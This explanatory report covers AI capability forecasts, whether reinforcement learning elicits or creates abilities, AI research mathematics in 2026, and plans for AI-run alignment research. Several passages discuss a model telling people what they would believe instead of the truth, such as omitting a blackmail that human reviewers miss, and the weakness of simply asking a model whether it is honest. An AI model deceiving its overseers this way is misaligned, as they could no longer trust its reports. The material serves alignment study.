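Epoch AI separately expects spending to slow because bigger projects take longer. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its results. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

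Including algorithmic progress makes a bigger difference, because Nesov's figures count only raw compute. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that better algorithms had recently improved performance on practical tasks as much as a 4.5-fold annual increase in compute would. With compute itself growing 3.5-fold, this gives a 16-fold annual increase in effective compute, the amount that would have produced the same results with the old algorithms. If growth in raw compute falls to 1.4-fold a year, effective compute still grows 6.3-fold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then takes 1.5 times as long as before, whereas each tenfold increase in raw compute takes 3.7 times as long.

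The calculation also depends on elicitation, because Greenblatt's rate includes gains from reinforcement learning and other methods that do not improve next-token prediction. This is the main reason it is higher than the 3-fold rate that Epoch AI found for pretraining. If those gains ran out and only the 3-fold rate remained, progress would slow by a factor of 1.9. Algorithmic progress would probably weaken as well, since researchers need compute for experiments. One of Nesov's readers guessed that the rate would halve two or three years after a freeze on compute and hiring. Halving Greenblatt's rate on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, would slow progress by a factor of 2.5. Both slowdowns are serious, but milder than the raw compute figures alone would imply.

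Slower compute growth would also take time to slow AI progress. Greenblatt expects a lag of perhaps two or three years. If compute growth falls in 2029, forecasters may see little effect on AI progress before 2031.

### How much room a benchmark leaves

The difference between the two answers is easiest to see on a single benchmark. Suppose a base model solves 20% of the problems in one attempt and 60% at least once in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves 45% in one attempt.

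If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, and 256 attempts is a fair measure of practical reach, the developer has gained 25 of the 40 available points and can gain at most 15 more. Going past 60% on this benchmark would then require a better base model. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, more training can take the same base model past 60%.

Until the score gets close to 60%, though, the two answers predict the same results. How long that takes depends on how fast reinforcement learning compute grows. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, the remaining 15 points last as follows:

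| Annual growth in reinforcement learning compute | Points gained per year | Years until 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.5 |
| 3.55-fold | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.5 | 10 |

Curves usually flatten as they approach a limit, so the last few points would take longer. A developer that raises its reinforcement learning compute quickly would find out within a couple of years whether pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can reach. In Nesov's slow scenario, finding out could take a decade.

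If training is long enough to find everything the base model solves within 10,000 attempts, and that is, say, 70% of the problems, the score can still rise by 25 points instead of 15.

One of Nesov's readers suggested a way around the limit even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has. A developer could use the trained model to write large amounts of correct text and pretrain a new base model on it. The new model might solve 45% of the problems in one attempt and would solve more with 100, so reinforcement learning could improve it again. The developer could then repeat the cycle. The reader thought this plausible in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the text, but did not know whether the gains would level off.

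However, the cycle raises the limit only if the new base model solves problems that the old one did not solve in 256 attempts. If the new model also reaches only 60%, the developer has a more reliable starting point but the same 15 points to gain. The new model might do better, because practice on the easier solutions could help with harder problems, but that would require some of the generalisation that supporters of the elicitation view doubt.

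### Capability trends through 2026

Public measurements show no clear sign that frontier models have reached such a limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

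If models without reasoning are a fair guide to base models, pretraining adds about 6 points a year to the index. Elicitation would add a temporary boost, and once developers had used it up, growth would return to roughly the base models' rate. Over three years, the index would then rise 18 points instead of 42, a difference nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two years of steady growth make it unlikely that the boost was small and already used up by 2025, but they do not rule out a larger boost that is still continuing. The 6-point figure may also be too low, because developers have had less reason to release their best base models without reasoning training.

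METR's time horizons are harder to interpret because models have exceeded the range that its tasks can measure reliably. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By April 2026 it had reached about 17 hours, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also does not measure some models, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A plateau in the second half of 2026 could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

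The last models within METR's range do not settle the question either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic models released three months apart. Their 80% horizons were about 49 and 70 minutes. If training had only made independent, equally difficult steps more reliable, both horizons would have grown by the same factor, but the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon 1.4-fold. The difference may be noise, since the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

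In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores of unreleased models. Globaia reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

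Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

Data from everyday work suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade. RLVR depends on the same kind of task, so a gap like this would appear if reinforcement learning helped most where grading is easy. That could happen whether reinforcement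 learning elicits existing capabilities or creates new ones.

### Why continued progress fits both answers

None of these trends follows a single base model. Between releases, developers may change the base model, the amount of reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses to answer, and the published score reflects all three.

Suppose the developer in the benchmark example pretrains a better base model, which solves 30% of the problems in one attempt and 75% within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it scores 65%, which is still within reach of the new base model. But people outside the company, who see the score rise from 45% to 65%, past the old limit of 60%, may conclude that reinforcement learning created new abilities. More inference compute can also raise the limit, because a model allowed to write 32,000 tokens can finish solutions that it would have had to abandon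 at 8,000.

Outsiders often don't know whether the base model changed. SemiAnalysis reported that o3 used GPT-4o as its base model, but Nesov and Greenblatt both thought it probably used GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, one base model supported several generations of improvement. That would be impressive for elicitation alone, but refuting the elicitation explanation would also require the base model's score at large k. If Nesov and Greenblatt are right, some of the gain from o1 to o3 came from pretraining, though Greenblatt considered GPT-4.1 only slightly better than GPT-4o and credited most of the gain to reinforcement learning.

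The same doubt applies to METR's finding about Anthropic. Even if total training compute grew no faster than before, Anthropic could have divided it differently or improved its pretraining algorithms. AI systems that help with research can speed up work on pretraining as well as on reinforcement learning. Faster progress is therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, as long as base models keep improving.

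Another explanation is that one unusually large training run caused a single jump. According to Globaia, Norman, Landes and Waterman suggested this in the publication Scheme and thought it fitted the data as well as a self-reinforcing speedup. The elicitation view would predict such a jump from a larger base model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models could show a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models do not fit this explanation.

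A slowdown would be no easier to interpret. Benchmark scores could flatten because developers ran short of compute or good training problems, even if reinforcement learning was still creating abilities.

### What forecasters assume about reinforcement learning

Few forecasters say which answer they rely on. Greenblatt comes closest to explicitly leaving the question open. In May 2025, he listed as an unanswered question whether gains from reinforcement learning would soon run out if it mainly elicits abilities the model already has. He guessed that performance on tasks such as software engineering would keep improving steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute for at least two or three more tenfold increases. He also estimated that developers could use about 30 times as much as OpenAI had used for o3 before running out of available compute. That is only about one and a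 half tenfold increases, so a lack of compute could slow progress before the returns diminished.

One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, because it had worked in earlier systems without pretraining and because OpenAI was investing so heavily in it. The investment is weak evidence, since making existing abilities reliable is also worth a lot of money.

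Ord's pessimism rests on the shallow slope he estimated, which is compatible with either answer.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects much faster progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because they now thought METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, which a company would value more than all its human software engineers combined, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

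After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Superhuman here means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. According to Globaia's summary, the amount of progress in 2027 depends heavily on the cause of the speedup. The year brings about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate if the current pace holds, but four to five years' worth in the group's model if each gain speeds up the next.

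Effective compute, horizons, programmers' speedup and revenue all combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate them without deciding whether reinforcement learning elicits capabilities or creates them, but they must assume that whatever produced the trend will continue until the milestone. If reinforcement learning elicits capabilities, new base models have to arrive quickly enough to supply more of them. This assumption is modest when the milestone is a year away, but a forecast for 2035 would depend on it much more.

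Forecasters who disagree about how likely the speedup is to compound make the same unstated assumption. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the speedup compounds, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam disputes the benchmark trends that such forecasts depend on, and his objection would apply equally under either answer.

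| Forecaster | Forecast | Stated view of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Possible long slowdown after about 2029 | Slowdown requires that it mostly elicits, which he leaves uncertain |
| Ord | Another GPT-sized gain from reinforcement learning alone is unaffordable | Poor returns, with or without a ceiling |
| Greenblatt | Steady returns for two or three more tenfold increases | Open question |
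| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | None in the headline forecast |
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year if the speedup compounds | None in the headline forecast |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None in the headline forecast |
| Naam | Real-world ability well below benchmark extrapolations | None in the headline argument |

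### Observations that would separate the answers

The most useful evidence would come from successive reinforcement learning runs on one published base model. A developer could train it with one, ten and a hundred times some starting amount of compute, supplying new problems as the model improved, and test each version on the same held-out problems. Elicitation predicts that the base model, given enough attempts, will solve nearly everything the trained versions can. Creation predicts that later versions will score higher with one attempt than the base model does with a very large number. It also predicts that, when both models get the same number of attempts, the number at which the base model catches up will rise with further training, or the base model will never catch up.

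The base model would need thousands of attempts, because it has to fail about 3,000 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate on a problem is below one in 1,000. Both models should also have the same limit on answer length. These controls came up when one of Nesov's readers cited DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system that writes machine-checked proofs, as a possible counterexample. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 86.6% with 1,024 attempts to 88.9% with 8,192. Nesov answered that the result needs to be compared with the base model's scores across different numbers of attempts, and that the trained model might score higher simply because it writes longer answers. He also asked whether most of the later training had been reinforcement learning.

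Cursor has done part of this experiment by using 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, but it did not compare the result with thousands of attempts by that pretrained model. For long tasks, the experimenter would also have to test individual steps, as Kwa's 20-step example shows.

Records of how base models have improved would also help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had changed over time and asked other developers to do the same. Forecasters could compare these figures with benchmark scores. If scores kept rising while perplexity barely changed for a long period, pretraining would be a less likely explanation for the gains. If scores rose only when perplexity fell, that would be weak evidence for elicitation, because a better base model also gives reinforcement learning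 a better starting point. Perplexity figures are comparable only if developers compute them on the same text, and a small change in the average can hide a large change in rare abilities.

Tests that stop a model from writing out its reasoning can separate improvements in the network from the effect of longer answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) describes such tests on 37 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four, so the newer network can do more without written reasoning. The improvement could have come from pretraining or reinforcement learning, since both change the network. Running the same tests on the model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

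## Whether a model trained on human text can give superhuman answers

Some forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers, which would have to give answers that no person could give, even though their pretraining consisted mostly of predicting what people wrote. Whether this pretraining holds a model back depends on what the model has learned about the world (its knowledge limit) and how much of that it puts into its answers (its report limit). For example, a model might have learned a regularity in chemistry that no chemist has noticed, but still answer questions about it as a chemist would, because its training text contains chemists' answers.

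Even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, it can change the model's answers, so they won't necessarily stay at human level.

### Asking a predictor for a solution

*Thoughts on GPT-n*, a LessWrong post by Ulisse Mini, states a strong form of the report limit. Mini argues that prompting "GPT-n", a future model that has only learned to predict text, with "A solution to the alignment problem:" will never work. In human writing, those words introduce a proposal by somebody who has not solved the problem, so the model would write another such proposal. It might understand more physics than any physicist, but it would not report this understanding, because no human author would have written it down.

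This claim applies only to pretraining. Mini expected that developers could access the hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the model, applying reinforcement learning or having it improve itself, though he was unsure how hard that would be.

A different prompt might also help. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model that has learned a pattern in the planets' movements that astronomers have missed. The model should answer as an astronomer would if somebody asks it where Venus will be on June 16th, but it should use the better pattern if it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because an observer writes down where the planet actually is. An unsolved research problem has no record of observations like this for the model to complete.

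Making the prompt look like a document from a more advanced future wouldn't help much either. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that a text describing radically new science is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a true account, so a good predictor would continue it accordingly.

### Whether prediction stops at human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, has argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. An author can multiply 53 by 61 and write down the product followed by the two primes. A model that sees 3,233 first has to factorise it to predict what comes next. With large primes, the multiplication is still easy, but the factorising is far beyond any person. Similarly, scientists copy their results from their instruments, but a model that predicts a results section has to anticipate how the experiment turned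 out. Predicting people's errors is also harder than making them. The training objective therefore continues to reward improvement beyond human level.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed about the objective but doubted that much could be inferred about real models from its difficulty. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a player can win a third of the time without learning to break it. Language models are also far from predicting text perfectly, so the difficulty of doing so doesn't show what they have learned.

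Christiano thought it more useful to ask whether a model does its most valuable thinking while working out what a person would say, or through the steps of reasoning it writes when it predicts a person's words. His test is to have a model predict how a news story will turn out, and separately predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some ways, but thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks.

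RLVR on written reasoning starts from such copied steps. The model's answers can still be better than people's, because a long enough chain of reliable human steps can lead to conclusions nobody has reached.

Cotton-Barratt expects models trained only on text to settle near human level, because progress on abilities they acquire by emulating human writing should slow somewhere near the best human performance. He thinks the common argument that human ability is not a special point, so a system that approaches it quickly will pass it quickly, doesn't apply to these abilities. If he is right, it would be a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range. He exempts from this reasoning abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as finding patterns in data. He also thinks fine-tuning, or software that organises many calls to a model, could eventually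 lead to strong superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what perfect prediction would require, and Cotton-Barratt's is about what realistic predictors learn, so both could be right. Neither argument gives an upper limit on what a model can do after a lot of reinforcement learning.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Even without reinforcement learning, a model trained to predict human text can do better than the people who wrote it. Cunningham gives five ways this can happen. One is that a model that gives the typical answer avoids individuals' random errors, though it keeps any error that most people share. Another is that people mostly write about what they know, so the model answers questions about fish like a fish biologist and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian, but also questions about star signs like an astrologer.

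A model can also combine observations made by different people. Cunningham shows this with a small algebraic model, which we can picture as a machine with three switches. Each switch adds its weight to the machine's output when on and subtracts it when off. The weights are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows them. Anna and Ben have both seen an output of 8 with every switch on. Anna has also seen 4 with only the second switch off, and Ben has seen 6 with only the third off. Neither has seen the machine with the second and third switches both off, when the output is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

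From her two observations, Anna can work out that the second weight is 2 and that the other two add up to 6. If she has no reason to treat those two differently, her best guess is 3 each. Ben can work out that the third weight is 1 and guesses 3.5 for each of the others. A model that learns from both records has enough information to find all three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Predicted output with switches 2 and 3 off |
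|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Ben | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Model trained on both records | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The model gets the right answer because it pools Anna's and Ben's observations rather than their predictions. Averaging their predictions would give −1.5, which is wrong.

The advantage disappears if people write about things they haven't seen. Suppose Anna and Ben wrote down their guesses for every combination of switches. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the average of their weights, 3.25, 2.75 and 2. It would get the new question wrong, and it would also predict 2.5 for the machine with only the second switch off, where Anna had seen a 4. A model trained on text from a field full of confident speculation could end up giving worse answers than the best-informed people who wrote that text.

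Cunningham's other two mechanisms do not require pooling. A model may start with better assumptions about which patterns are likely, as in the Venus example. He found no clear case of this in language models, though simple statistical formulas have long beaten experts at some clinical judgements. A model may also learn tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state. For example, many people can recognise a persuasive text but not write one, and a model that has learned their judgements can search for the text they would rate highest. In one experiment he cites, people preferred summaries by a model that had learned from human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that it is unclear whether the human writers were trying to meet the raters' standard.

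How impressive these mechanisms are depends on what counts as superhuman. A model can beat the average person, and even the person who does best across all questions, by removing noise and combining specialists' knowledge. It needs one of the other three mechanisms to beat whoever does best on each question. The model in the switch example beats everyone on its question, since the closest human guess was off by 3.

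When he wrote, Cunningham could not find a clear question that a language model answered correctly and no human could. This was partly because many benchmarks use human labels as the correct answers, so a model that was right where all the labellers were wrong would lose marks.

### What the grader rewards

Training can have the same problem as those benchmarks. Suppose human labellers are right about 980 of 1,000 training questions. A model that always gives the true answer matches their labels 98% of the time, while a model that perfectly predicts their answers matches every time. If a program checked the answers against the truth instead, the two scores would be reversed. On the 980 questions where the labellers are right, both models get full marks from either grader.

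Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* analyses this choice between "how a human will answer" and "the real answer". In his example, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People supply the training answers after seeing the later footage. The model may predict that somebody will blackmail Alice in a way that people reviewing the footage would miss. When asked, a model that has learned to give the real answer will mention the blackmail, while one that has learned to predict human answers will leave it out.

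Christiano gives two reasons why training may favour the human answer. The training data contains human mistakes, and only a model that predicts them fits the data perfectly. The human answer may also be simpler to learn. In his invented example, the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. A rule for giving human answers might need only 1,000 more, because the picture already includes people and the rule only has to point to what they would say. A rule for giving true answers might need 10,000 more, because it has to spell out how language relates to everything in the picture.

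Christiano proposes training one model to give both answers, using questions on which they should agree. The two rules together take 11,000 bits to describe. But requiring them to agree rules out most possible accounts of how people use language, which shortens the description of people by about 10,000 bits. The net length is 1,000 bits, the same as for the human answer alone. This makes the real answer only as easy to learn as the human one. To make training prefer the real answer, Christiano would add questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong and a slower process, with more evidence and help from AI, gets right. He considered some of his assumptions heroic and doubted that the details would hold up.

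Asking the model whether it is being honest would not show whether it is, because a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe will say yes, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates.

For questions whose answers can be checked automatically, developers already have the kind of data Christiano wanted. When a model is trained to prove theorems and a program checks each proof, a wrong proof gets no reward, even if it is the one a typical mathematician would give. The check removes the report limit on those questions, at least to the extent that it tests for the truth. Unit tests, for example, do this only partly, because a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs.

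People can recognise some good answers they could not have written, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to give better answers than they would have written. But when they cannot tell whether a convincing answer is good, training rewards it anyway. This may happen with proposals for aligning AI, which are harder to check than theorems.

It is unclear what happens when developers use both kinds of training. A model that learns to give real answers in mathematics might also give them elsewhere, or it might give them only to questions that a program will check and give human answers to the rest. Training would reward both habits equally.

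### Labels from the model itself

Developers could avoid human graders' mistakes by having the base model supply its own labels. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described one such algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) starts with unlabelled examples and searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

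sum over examples i of log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples)

If the labels "true" and "false" follow one concept that the model understands, such as whether a sum is correct, the model can easily predict each label from the other labeled examples, which it couldn't do if the labels were random. But it could also easily predict labels that were all the same, so the algorithm scores logical consistency too. For instance, the algorithm can't mark two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct, or prefer response A to B and also B to A.

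There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM labels one example at a time and accepts or rejects each new label according to how it changes the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced. For larger datasets, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a version that labels everything at once and splits the data into parts. It relabels each part with a model trained on the others, and repeats.

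Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 base models. The models judged whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (a version of GSM8K), and which of two responses was more helpful (Alpaca). ICM matched fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own labels and beat fine-tuning on labels from crowdworkers.

They also used ICM to train Claude 3 Haiku as a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. This reward model did better on the RewardBench test than one trained with human labels. They then used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another AI model rated this assistant's responses better than those of an assistant trained with human supervision, though people might have rated them differently.

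The method fails when the concept the researchers want is not salient to the model, meaning the model wouldn't readily use it to sort the examples. If somebody prefers poems about the sun, ICM does no better than chance at labelling poems by that preference. It also needs many examples in the prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs.

Salience matters for superhuman questions because "what people believe" is also a coherent concept. On TruthfulQA, the model found labels close to the true ones, perhaps because much of its training text corrects common misconceptions. If everyone who wrote about a question in the training text got it wrong, the human answer would probably be more salient, and the score would not favour the true one. The experiments could not test this because the researchers needed known answers to measure accuracy, so they show only that a model can do without human labels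 on questions that people can answer.

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate between models and Karan and Du's sampling method as ways of finding the behaviour that, taken as a whole, is most likely under a pretrained model. This is equivalent to finding the behaviour with the shortest description in terms of what the model has already learned. The paper calls the process semi-supervised because the pretraining text supplies the guidance that labels would otherwise give. These methods can therefore raise the report limit, but they can only bring out what came from pretraining.

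### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the best test of superhuman answers, because people can check a proof they could not have found. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the 50 problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But a benchmark needs known answers, so specialists had already solved these problems. The score shows only that one model can match specialists in many fields, as we would expect from Cunningham's second mechanism.

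Unsolved problems are a stronger test if they really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marked a problem "open" when he personally did not know of a solution.

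Models later produced new results rather than finding existing ones in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 1196, posed in 1966, about sets of large whole numbers in which no member divides another. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for years found the proof surprising because it avoided a move from analysis to probability that everyone working on the subject had made since 1935. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten more long-standing problems. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

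OpenAI released a much larger set of results on 6 October. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. This estimate is rough because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

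The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them.

It is still uncertain how much of this is correct. By late November, the release included proofs for about 42% of the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative had said about half the results were released without full verification. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated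 an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

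Other proofs are hard to check because they are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI had already acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. When a proof has no formal version, its readers are in much the same position as Christiano's labellers and may miss a subtle error.

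Where Lean has confirmed a model's proof of a previously unproved statement, the model has given an answer that no person had given. This counts against the view that training on human text limits a model to human answers. It doesn't contradict Mini, who thought that further training could produce answers that prompting a pure predictor could not. It also provides little evidence about questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

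### Whether the base model already held the proofs

These results do not show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to find the proofs or elicited an ability the base model already had. OpenAI has not published the base model's results on the same problems, named the model, or released the prompts.

Each view can explain the successes. Training may only have made familiar steps reliable enough for the model to finish a long proof, as in Kwa's 20-step example. The model would then have solved an open problem using only steps that the base model could already take. But a proof might also depend on one step that the base model would almost never take, and mathematicians could not tell from the finished proof which explanation was correct.

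Problem 1196 looks like a possible case of creation, because a base model would probably start with the same step that human authors had used for 90 years. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the base model would choose the other first step. If it did so once in 100 attempts, elicitation would be enough to explain the result.

It is sometimes unclear whether the key ideas came from the model. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Information Age, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

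Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or went against expert opinion, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model did pose them, its successes may partly reflect its skill at choosing questions it could answer.

The Lean proofs would make it practical to test the base model step by step, because they supply partial solutions and a way to check each continuation. OpenAI could cut each proof off at many points, sample the base model's next step, and use Lean to check which attempts are valid. The trained model would then have to try to finish the proof from each valid step, because a valid step can still lead to a dead end. The base model's pretraining text would also have to predate the manuscripts. If nearly every proof could be completed this way,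 elicitation would explain the results. If a proof repeatedly stalled at the same point and no other route worked, that would be evidence that training had created something new.

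## The plan to have near-human-level AI do alignment research

Unlike a Lean proof, a proposal for controlling an AI system much more capable than people cannot be checked by a computer. Some AI developers still hope that AI systems will do much of the work on such proposals. They plan to build a near-human-level AI researcher, one that does research about as well as human experts, and make it trustworthy enough to use at that level. They would then have many copies of it work on alignment and use the results to align a stronger system, which could do better alignment research.

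The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for this plan in his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of research, which may have to be done quickly if AI systems are already speeding up AI development, and human researchers are few and slow. He also argues that the plan is no harder than having people do all the research themselves. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so anyone able to build one could also build a trustworthy AI researcher. And people might be able to build the researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence directly.

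### From OpenAI's 2022 proposal to the current versions

In 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the first such system a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), he and two colleagues wrote that a way to align arbitrarily capable systems was probably very hard to find. They aimed instead for a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, train others to help people judge models' work, and train models to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it.

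To show that models can help people judge work, they cited an experiment in which a model criticised its own summaries. People who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. But flaws are easier to find in a summary than in research, and the figure doesn't measure how many flaws people still missed.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale it up with vast amounts of compute. To test its methods, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with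 Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, describes the goal as a trustworthy AI researcher that would then solve the rest of the problem.

The team didn't last four years. By 2025, Carlsmith was calling it OpenAI's "old" superalignment team. But OpenAI kept a version of the goal. In September 2026, it said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This system would therefore also help make AI more capable, unlike the researcher planned in 2023, which was meant to work only on alignment. OpenAI lists the automated researcher among its three main goals and says AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI systems that improve their successors will also find new ways to align them, while many safety experts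 fear letting AI improve itself in this way.

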